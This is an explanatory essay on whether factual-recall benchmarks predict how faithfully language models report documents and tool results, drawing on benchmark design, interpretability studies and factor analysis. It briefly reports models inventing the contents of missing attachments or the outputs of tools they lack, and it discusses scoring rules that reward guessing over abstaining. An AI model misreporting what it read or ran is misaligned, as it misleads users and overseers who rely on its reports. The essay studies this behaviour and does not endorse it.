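# Do tests of factual recall predict whether a language model reports documents and tool results faithfully?

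## What recall tests and in-context tests measure

A language model can take facts from its weights or from its prompt. Training stores many facts in the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, and the model can often reproduce those facts when a user asks. The prompt can include a document that a user or a program supplies for the model to work from. Developers often rank models for factual reliability by testing only recall from the weights, although much of the work people give models depends on facts in the prompt.

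One question from such a test reads: "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" A model that receives only this question has to recall the date, 24 June 1896. If a user instead gives the model a ten-page museum report on Racim, with the date on page two, and asks for a one-page summary, the model can work entirely from the report. It has to reproduce the date and whatever else it selects accurately, and add nothing that the report lacks. It may do this perfectly without ever having learned the date, or attach the date to the wrong person even though it can recall it when asked.

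A closed-book test measures parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights without consulting a document or tool. In an in-context task, the prompt contains the needed information, either in a document or in a tool return, which is the data or message that a search engine, database or other program returns when the model calls it.

The two kinds of test also apply different standards. Context faithfulness requires the supplied material to support everything the answer asserts, whether or not that material is true. Factual correctness requires the answer to be true, whatever the material says. Suppose the museum report misprints Racim's birth year, 1896, as 1869. A summary that gives 1869 is faithful but incorrect, while one that silently gives 1896 is correct but unfaithful. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides research on factuality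 in the same way, and its document test forbids a model to bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. Closed-book tests can score only correctness, because the prompt supplies no source material. Comparing a recall score with a document score therefore means comparing different standards as well as different tasks.

### Closed-book tests

OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, late 2024), set the pattern for the current tests. Human annotators wrote short questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time and a link to a supporting web page. A question stayed in the set only if a second annotator independently gave the same answer and at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. The finished set holds 4,326 questions. A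 third annotator answered a random 1,000 of them, and from the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items are faulty, usually because the question is ambiguous or reputable sources contradict each other.

Another language model, called the judge model, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstention, where the tested model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

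In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut this set to 1,000 questions, including the Racim question. They allowed one question per source page and removed near-duplicates; 119 of the original questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed questions whose source sites restrict the use of their pages for AI training, balanced the types of answer (nearly a third had been dates), and fixed or dropped questions on which sources disagreed. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range, so that 8,333 is now accepted where the reference answer is 8,282. Because this kind of cleaning makes a test easier, they restored the difficulty by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong and discarding ones that all three got right.

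Models score close to perfect on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for testing parametric knowledge. Nearly all the difficulty of its questions lies in remembering the answer rather than in finding it and reading it off a page.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous, too easy or dependent on one source's wording. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined group for science, engineering and mathematics. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The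 judge model can give a fourth grade, "partially correct", to an answer that is accurate but too coarse, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the reference is 24.8. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' live *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard still listed 6,000 questions and the same scoring.

FACTS Parametric is one of a group of four Google tests described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,104 questions reflect things that many users have wanted to know, such as "kevin abstract hometown", though the designers chose the least common topics from the eligible pool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, produced a provisional answer to each question. The designers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer and five open-weight models, working from memory, all failed to give it. Three human annotators then checked each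 item. The designers required support from Wikipedia because nearly every model has probably trained on it, so a wrong answer more likely reflects a failure to retain or retrieve the fact than its absence from the training data.

All of these designers selected questions that were difficult for particular models. A model with 50% accuracy on FACTS Parametric is wrong on half of a set from which the designers had removed every question that any of five other models could answer. This does not mean it is wrong half the time in ordinary use. The score compares models on hard questions and is weak evidence of how often a model errs elsewhere.

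OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) leaves open whether a model that gives correct short answers also writes correct long ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this by asking 16 models the same factual questions, first alone and then inside a more complex query. The answers to the two versions were systematically inconsistent. For example, a model could give Einstein's birth date when asked for it but fail to give the same date when writing about his life. Both versions relied on memory, so the result concerns only recall. Still, if a short recall test is an uncertain guide to longer recall, separate evidence is needed to show that it predicts how faithfully a model reports what it reads.

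### Document tests

FACTS Grounding tests long answers about a document in the prompt. Human annotators wrote the 1,719 requests, which call for summaries, answers to questions or rewritten documents in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a maximum of 32,000. Each prompt instructs the model to use only the document. The annotators avoided requests that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a failure would point to careless reading rather than a hard problem.

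The second version, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, keeps these prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Each judge fails a response if the prompt does not support every claim that needs support. The judges also check whether the response does what the user asked, because a model could otherwise score well by being vague. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons that a company's third-quarter revenue fell, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful but counts as inaccurate because it gives no specific reasons. The final score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges.

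The documents come from the web, so some models have probably seen some of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that the instruction to stay within the document tests something training does not directly optimise, and that all frontier models share the advantage. That seems adequate for ranking models, but less so for separating memory from reading. A model that remembers a document well can produce a supported claim without reading it carefully, and the judge checks only whether the document supports the claim. Memory of the document might therefore raise a model's scores on both the recall test and the document test.

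Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that tests only summaries. The original dataset had 1,000 articles. The current one, which is private, has more than 7,700, each up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are simple texts such as news features, and the rest are harder texts, such as a passage from the reference manual of an electronic device. The prompt tells the model to summarise using only the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its internal knowledge, and to make the summary no longer than 20% of the passage's length. It also tells the model to reply with a fixed refusal sentence if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

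Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes refusals from the calculation and reports them separately as an answer rate, whereas FACTS Grounding counts a response that fails to address the request against the model. Vectara also publishes average summary length but does not fail a summary for saying too little, so a model that writes short, safe summaries may do better on Vectara's test than on FACTS Grounding.

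Neither test gives the model a tool result to report. FACTS Search, another of Google's four tests, provides a search engine, but its judge compares only the final answer with a reference answer. A model that ignored the search results and answered correctly from memory would get full marks.

### Formulas, and two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, with *N* the total. AA-Omniscience reports three figures:

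$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

When no answer is graded as partial, the last formula becomes incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions. The denominator includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate is the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

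SimpleQA's headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions attempted. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and answers *c* correctly, its F-score is 2*c*/(*N* + *A*).

The formulas penalize wrong answers differently. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize them at all, so a model should always guess. Under the F-score, one more attempt with probability *q* of being right adds 2*q* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the score whenever *q* exceeds about half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore benefits from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues noticed a version of this problem and proposed a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead. The net score is their proposal with a penalty of one point, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50%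 confidence; a penalty of nine points would raise that threshold to 90%. But a model that abstained from every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

In this invented example, two models each take a test of 100 questions, and no answer is partially correct. The cautious model usually abstains and answers few questions correctly, while the guessing model almost never abstains and answers three times as many correctly.

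| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 36 |
| Abstained | 70 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 60% |
| Net score | +10 | +24 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 10/30 = 33% | 36/96 = 37.5% |

The guessing model has higher accuracy and a higher net score, but its hallucination rate is about seven times the other model's. Yet the answers the two models give are almost equally likely to be wrong. A model that abstains from all 100 questions has a hallucination rate of 0%, while a model that gets 99 right and one wrong has a rate of 100%. On the real leaderboard, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in August 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate is a useful measure of willingness to abstain, but it is easy to misread as a general frequency of false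 statements.

Vectara's hallucination rate is a different fraction under the same name:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{summaries that HHEM flags}}{\text{summaries that the model produced}}$$

If a model refuses 5 of 100 articles and HHEM flags 19 of the other 95 summaries, the rate is 20%. This calculation leaves out refused articles, whereas AA-Omniscience counts refusals in the denominator, which lowers its rate. AA-Omniscience also grades one short fact at a time, while a summary may contain dozens of claims. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of lacking support, a summary with 20 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 18% of the time. A rate of 18% over whole summaries is therefore compatible with a very low error rate on individual facts. An 18% rate on both tests would not show that a model is equally reliable in both settings.

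### What "predict" could mean

Cheng and colleagues test document summarising and factual recall separately because, they write, a model that excels at one may struggle with the other. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience may suit work with tools, because they are better able to recognise when they should look something up. That suggestion is about when a model calls a tool, which is separate from how accurately it reports the result.

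Whether recall scores predict faithfulness depends on what someone wants to forecast. A buyer choosing between models needs a ranking, so recall scores are enough if the model with the better score usually also writes the more faithful summaries. The size of the gap does not matter. Testing this would require running both kinds of test on the same set of models and checking whether the two rankings correlate.

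A hospital that plans to summarise patient records needs to know how many summaries in 1,000 will contain something the record does not support. Even a perfect ranking of models would not supply this number. Forecasting it would require a formula that converts a recall score into a rate of unfaithful summaries, checked on models that were not used to fit it. This is much harder than predicting a ranking, because closed-book questions are deliberately difficult and error rates on the two kinds of test have different denominators.

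A team replacing its model with a newer version needs to forecast whether, for example, a ten-point rise in recall accuracy will make summaries more faithful. A correlation across many models can mislead here. Small, medium and large models might score 20%, 40% and 60% on recall and produce unfaithful summaries 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, so that recall ranks them perfectly by faithfulness. But if the developer of the medium model trained it on more facts and raised its recall to 50%, its rate of unfaithful summaries would not necessarily fall to 7.5%. The large model may read documents better for reasons unrelated to how many facts it stores. Only a comparison of the same model before and after a known change can show whether raising recall makes its summaries more faithful.

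## The case that recall and faithful reading are separate capabilities

If recall and faithful reading are separate capabilities, a developer could improve a model's memory for facts without making its summaries more faithful. The simplest argument that they are separate is that the two tasks require different things, so each allows errors that the other does not. To recall Mohammed Racim's birth date, a model needs to have stored the date and to be asked a question that prompts it to retrieve it. To report the date from the museum's document, it needs to find the right sentence, copy the date unchanged and add nothing.

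| Task | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The weights lack the fact | The model never learned when Racim was born |
| Recall | The model stored the fact but does not reach it | It gives the right date in reply to a direct question and a wrong one in a biography |
| Recall | The stored fact is out of date | It names a museum director who has since left |
| Reading | The model misses the passage | The summary states that the report gives no birth date |
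| Reading | The model uses the wrong passage | The summary gives Racim another painter's birth date |
| Reading | The model alters the content | "May have studied in Paris" becomes "studied in Paris" |
| Reading | The model adds a claim | The summary mentions a real prize that the report omits |

Some errors, such as misunderstanding the request or guessing instead of declining, can occur both when a model recalls facts and when it reads a document. The two capabilities can still be separate if the differences between models' recall scores come mostly from errors that a document would prevent. The design of the tests makes this plausible, since SimpleQA Verified becomes easy once a model can look up the answers, and FACTS Grounding avoids requests that need expert knowledge.

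### How researchers divide the errors

Cheng and colleagues expect some models that summarise well to struggle with recall, and vice versa, and their results include models of both kinds. They add that practical work, such as analysing financial reports, typically relies on both abilities. A wrong figure in such an analysis doesn't by itself show which ability failed.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, makes a finer division. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the material in the prompt, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. It treats factual correctness as separate from both.

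Examples from Bang and colleagues show that hallucination is different from factual error. If a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and a user asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. Describing the collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed is an extrinsic hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023, asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, may name Tokyo. That answer is false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

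Bang and colleagues want separate tests partly because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain when it is uncertain prevents made-up claims without adding knowledge, while giving it documents adds knowledge. But their scheme sorts errors by what a checker compares the output with, and two errors that need different checks can still have the same cause. They list flaws in architecture, training and text generation that can produce both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. The scheme is therefore a good reason to measure the two kinds of error separately, but much weaker evidence that models have two separate capabilities.

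Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) draws a different distinction, between factual and situational hallucinations. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as a wrong date or a fabricated citation. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own circumstances, such as responding to an attachment the user never provided or acting as though it had a tool it lacks. Anthropic treats the first as a problem of calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches its knowledge, and the second as a problem of self-awareness. Neither category quite covers a summary of a document the model did receive that adds a true claim the document doesn't support. The situational category is closer to tool reporting, since a model that invents the output of a nonexistent tool has misreported what it ran.

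### How a model recalls a fact

More direct evidence comes from experiments that disable parts of a model and record which abilities suffer. Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token of the text and update it through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. For position *i* at layer *l*, the update is

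$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+m_i^{l}$$

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *m* that of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because each part adds its contribution to a running total, researchers can set one contribution to zero and see what changes.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", to which the models correctly added "Apple", and found that recall typically runs in three steps:

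1. MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject at the position of its last token. When Geva and colleagues translated the numbers at that position back into words, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", among others.
2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position and write it at the final position.

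Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, at somewhat earlier layers, cut that probability by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, so the account does not cover all recall in these models.

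The popular shorthand that MLPs store facts and attention reads the prompt is too simple. In these results, recall ends with attention heads, which often hold links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Alibaba's Qwen models concentrate factual associations more in attention. Recall and reading both use attention, so if they use separate mechanisms, the difference must be in which heads and weights they use.

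### How a model copies from its prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that carry information from a document into an answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked about it. One such sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. They counted a head as copying a token if, while the model wrote that token, the head's strongest attention fell on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence that it copies in this way:

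$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies}}{\text{all tokens of the hidden sentence}}$$

Across four families of models, about 3% to 6% of attention heads had an average score above 0.1. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. When they disabled the top 50, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50, while disabling random other heads did much less damage. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them disabled, the model wrote fluently that the best thing to do was visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have known from training. The scores fell by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two results they report.

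Disabling retrieval heads hardly affected performance when the model had to answer general test questions immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues presume that the model was drawing on internal knowledge. This is weak evidence about recall, though, because one of their three tests, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, disabling the heads lowered its performance considerably, apparently because it could no longer refer back to the details of the question.

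*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a retrieval score, which counts only word-for-word copying, may miss heads involved in paraphrase, and summaries are mostly paraphrase. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a broader method to find heads and a cleaner test of recall. Disabling these heads severely damages retrieval from the prompt but leaves accuracy near its original level on questions such as which country Paris is in. The pattern holds across six models from three families.

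### Double dissociation

That result alone does not establish separate systems, because damage to a single resource shared by recall and reading could produce it too. Suppose a reading task needs 80 units of that resource and an easy recall question needs 50. Damage that leaves 60 units would make the reading task fail but still leave enough to answer the recall question.

With those tasks, the shared-resource account cannot explain damage that ruins recall but spares reading. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. If both patterns occur, a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain them, and each ability probably depends on something the other does not need.

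In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the MLP weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, to try to remove memorised material. They chose what to remove using curvature, which is roughly how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. Averaged over a large body of text, curvature is high for directions that many inputs use and low for directions that matter only to a few specific items, so they removed the low-curvature directions.

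The edited model kept 93% to 99% of its original accuracy on questions that came with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. One dataset, TriviaQA, appeared in both forms, with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on questions about who runs a given company, but barely changed on questions about a country's largest city. Closed-book tests consist largely of obscure facts, so this edit impairs the ability they measure.

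The edit also damages abilities other than factual recall. The edited model kept only 66% to 74% of its accuracy in mathematics. In one example it reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit seems to remove precise, narrowly used machinery in general, including factual memory.

Together, the two interventions make a reasonable double dissociation, but the recall test is weak. Which country Paris is in is a very easy question, and Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that a model can still recall common facts after damage that destroys its recall of rare ones. Disabling retrieval heads might therefore harm recall of obscure facts without affecting answers to easy questions. A stricter experiment would apply both interventions to one model and ask it the same difficult questions with and without a document.

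Even a perfect double dissociation would show only that recall and faithful reading each use at least one component that the other doesn't. They could still share many others, since both require understanding the question and writing a coherent answer. These experiments also test only whether a model can find and reproduce a passage. A faithful summary must also add nothing, and no one has located a set of attention heads responsible for that.

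### Where the two routes meet

Ordinary prompts can trigger both recall and copying at once. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from its weights. GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the copied word in 96% of cases.

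Ortu and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured "Apple", the stored answer, and "Google", the copied one. In the early layers, the model represents "Apple" mainly at the position of "iPhone" and "Google" mainly at the position of "Google" itself, which fits the idea of two routes. In later layers, attention writes most of the information about both answers to the final position. The heads that favour "Apple" mostly do so by suppressing "Google", and they attend to the same place in the prompt as the heads that promote copying.

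In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation in the more recent Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, disabling the head that contributed most to copying, or strengthening the two that contributed most to recall, raised the share of recalled answers only from 15% to 22%. Much of what looked like following the prompt was probably just repeating a sentence. When they turned the second half of the prompt into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the share of recalled answers in GPT-2 small rose from about 5% to about 50%.

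Work from 2026 also suggests that recall and reading use distinct mechanisms, with no fixed boundary between them. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, switched three models from recall to copying and back by adding steering signals to their internal activity, though restoring recall was more fragile. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that heads which favour the context and heads which favour memory can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's role can therefore depend on the prompt, so a map of "memory heads" and "reading heads" made with one kind of prompt may fail with another. A rival view is based on a separate question, which is how faithfulness changes when a document contradicts memory.

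### Separate parts can still improve together

Recall scores may still help predict faithfulness, because the same training run builds both sets of components. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in base models, before developers had trained them to chat or to handle longer documents, and a model also acquires most of its facts during base training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that further pretraining raised the average number of retrieval heads in one model from four to seven and kept all the earlier ones. Training a larger model for longer will probably improve both its memory and its copying.

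A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *s* stand for everything that benefits both abilities, such as scale and the quality of training, and let *u* and *v* stand for independent influences on recall and reading alone:

$$\text{recall}=s+u \qquad \text{reading}=s+v$$

If *u* and *v* vary equally from model to model, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(s)}{\operatorname{var}(s)+\operatorname{var}(u)}$$

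Across a mix of very small and very large models, the variance of *s* might be nine times that of *u*, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among leading models of similar size and training, the variance of *s* might be only a tenth that of *u*, which lowers the correlation to about 0.09. The internal components could be equally separate in both cases, so the correlation across models can neither prove nor refute the view that the capabilities are separate.

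The equations also assume that *s* helps both abilities equally, which appears to be false for size. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted growing shares of the weights of models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how many they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% relative to the original. They could remove 30% to 40% when the model answered questions from memory, 50% to 60% when the prompt included a supporting text, and about 70% when that text gave a made-up answer the model could not have remembered. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same imbalance. A larger model may therefore gain a lot of recall but only a little reading ability.

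However, Jin and colleagues tested reading with short answers that a model could copy from the text, and a badly damaged model can still do an easy task. Faithfully summarising a 32,000-token technical manual may depend on model size much more than their results suggest.

A model's willingness to answer can also make recall and faithfulness scores move together or apart. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on prompts that refer to something absent, such as a file that the user never attached. It avoided inventing the missing material 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 94% for Claude Mythos Preview. Yet its net scores on four closed-book tests were well above those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic suggests that both results occur because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which gains it correct answers on recall questions but makes it less accurate when the material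 is missing.

Differences in willingness to answer fit the comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of the four recall tests and also did better on requests for unavailable tools, scoring 95% against 87% for Mythos 5. They fit the comparison with Mythos Preview less well. Preview gave wrong answers on those three recall tests about as often as Mythos 5 and was about as likely to invent a tool's output, but it was much better at noticing a missing attachment. Willingness to answer can explain part of the gap between a recall score and behaviour in context, but Preview and Mythos 5 apparently differ in something else as well.

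## The case that one general capability drives both

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, which suggests that recall and reading are linked, although studies of the inner workings of single models suggest they are separate. If one broad capability drives most scores, a model that recalls more facts should also summarise documents more faithfully, and a recall test would be an easy way to rank models on both. There are also two reasons to expect a direct link. Readers use what they already know to understand a text, and a model that guesses when its memory fails may also guess when a document leaves something out.

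### Scores that rise together

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests.

Suppose many models take tests of trivia, reading and algebra. The correlation is 0.72 between trivia and reading, 0.63 between trivia and algebra, and 0.56 between reading and algebra. The simplest explanation is one general factor *g*. After rescaling all scores to the same mean and spread, a model's score on test *j* is

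$$x_j=\lambda_j g+e_j$$

where the loading λ is how strongly the test reflects the general factor, and *e* is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The three correlations then determine the three loadings. For trivia,

$$\lambda_{\text{trivia}}^2=\frac{0.72\times0.63}{0.56}=0.81$$

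so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for algebra. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so here the general factor explains 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to 27 tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 12 tests and a much larger sample of models from a public leaderboard. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal component analysis, a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance. So did *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation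 that tracks AI progress.

| Study | Models | Variance explained by the first factor or component | Did reading form a factor of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% | No, it shared a comprehension factor with factual knowledge |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | No, it merged with specialist knowledge |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Nearly 80% | No |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | About half | No |

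The 33% is not comparable with the other figures, because Burnell and colleagues' method spreads the common variance over three correlated factors instead of putting as much as possible into the first. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. But the factors they found were comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to predict text, which do not separate recall from reading. A test of summarizing BBC articles and a test of factual knowledge called WikiFact both loaded heavily on comprehension, and their scores had a correlation of 0.81.

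Ilić and Gignac expected reading and specialist knowledge to form separate factors, as they do in a leading theory of human intelligence. Their planned factor model did not give an interpretable result. The model that eventually fitted had a strong general factor and a weaker one covering both knowledge and reading. All 66 correlations between their tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests.

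This is fairly good evidence that factual knowledge and reading comprehension are correlated across models. However, the reading tests partly measure knowledge too. Two of Ilić and Gignac's three use school history questions with passages attached, and a model can answer some of those from recall without reading carefully. Both also belong to the same multiple-choice collection as the knowledge tests. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the correlation depends heavily on the knowledge test used. TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the same BBC summaries.

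Burnell and colleagues could have made a more direct comparison, because their source data included one set of questions both with and without a Wikipedia passage. They kept only the version with the passage because the two versions were very similar and they had too few models to support so many tasks.

None of the four studies clearly included a test of faithfulness. Burnell and colleagues do not say how they graded the summaries. If they graded them by similarity to a reference summary, a summary could score well while adding a claim that isn't in the article. The tests used by Ilić and Gignac and those listed by Ruan and colleagues score answers to questions, sentence completions or computer programs. The benchmarks weighted most heavily in Epoch AI's general component cover science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games.

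Applying these results to faithfulness is therefore an extrapolation, and the invented example shows how far it could go wrong. A new faithfulness test with a loading of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81 with trivia, while one with a loading of 0.2 would have a correlation of 0.18. The three original correlations would be the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to work out the new test's loading. The same problem occurs with real benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. One of the five was HumanEval, a programming test. Yet HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five.

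Extrapolating from benchmark scores sometimes works. Ruan and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well models would carry out multi-step tasks as agents, and they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance using only weaker models. But they found that programming ability drove performance on those tasks, and their benchmarks already included programming. None of the four studies includes a test of an ability that similarly drives how well a model avoids adding unsupported claims.

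### Model size and the general factor

Much of the general factor may reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor analysis borrowed from psychology goes wrong for language models because, unlike people, they have a known design parameter, size, that affects nearly every score. When he included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method did. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension scores correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, across models ranging from 410 million to 530 billion parameters.

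Someone who believes in one general capability can accept this, since recall would still predict reading for a buyer choosing between a very small model and a very large one. But the equations in the previous section showed that a shared influence such as size can produce a high correlation in a mixed group and almost none among models of similar strength. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. However, a 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on nearly any benchmark, so, as Epoch AI warns, benchmarks covering models from many years will show high correlations almost automatically.

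The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are compared. *BenchScope* (2026) compared MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about a story in the prompt. The correlation was about +0.5 across models of very different sizes but −0.64 in a selected group of 188 models, largely because the mix of model sizes differed. In that group, using MATH scores to pick a model for reasoning about stories would have worked worse than picking at random. MuSR does not measure faithfulness, so recall and faithfulness may not behave this way, but they could even if there is a general factor.

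Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Better recall would come with more faithful summaries in the deep world, but in the contingent world summaries would become more faithful only if developers worked on that too.

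Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is a weak second component. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on programming agents, and that focus did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence, which seems right because the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

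### Knowledge as an aid to reading

Correlations don't explain why recall and reading would be connected. One possible reason is that no document explains everything it says. A financial report may state that a central bank raised rates by "25 bp". A reader who doesn't know that a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point may write "25%" instead of "a quarter of a point". If the report says that an airline entered Chapter 11, a reader who doesn't know that American companies often keep operating under that kind of bankruptcy may write that the airline has closed. A reader may also need outside knowledge to see that "Number 10" and "the prime minister's office" are the same source.

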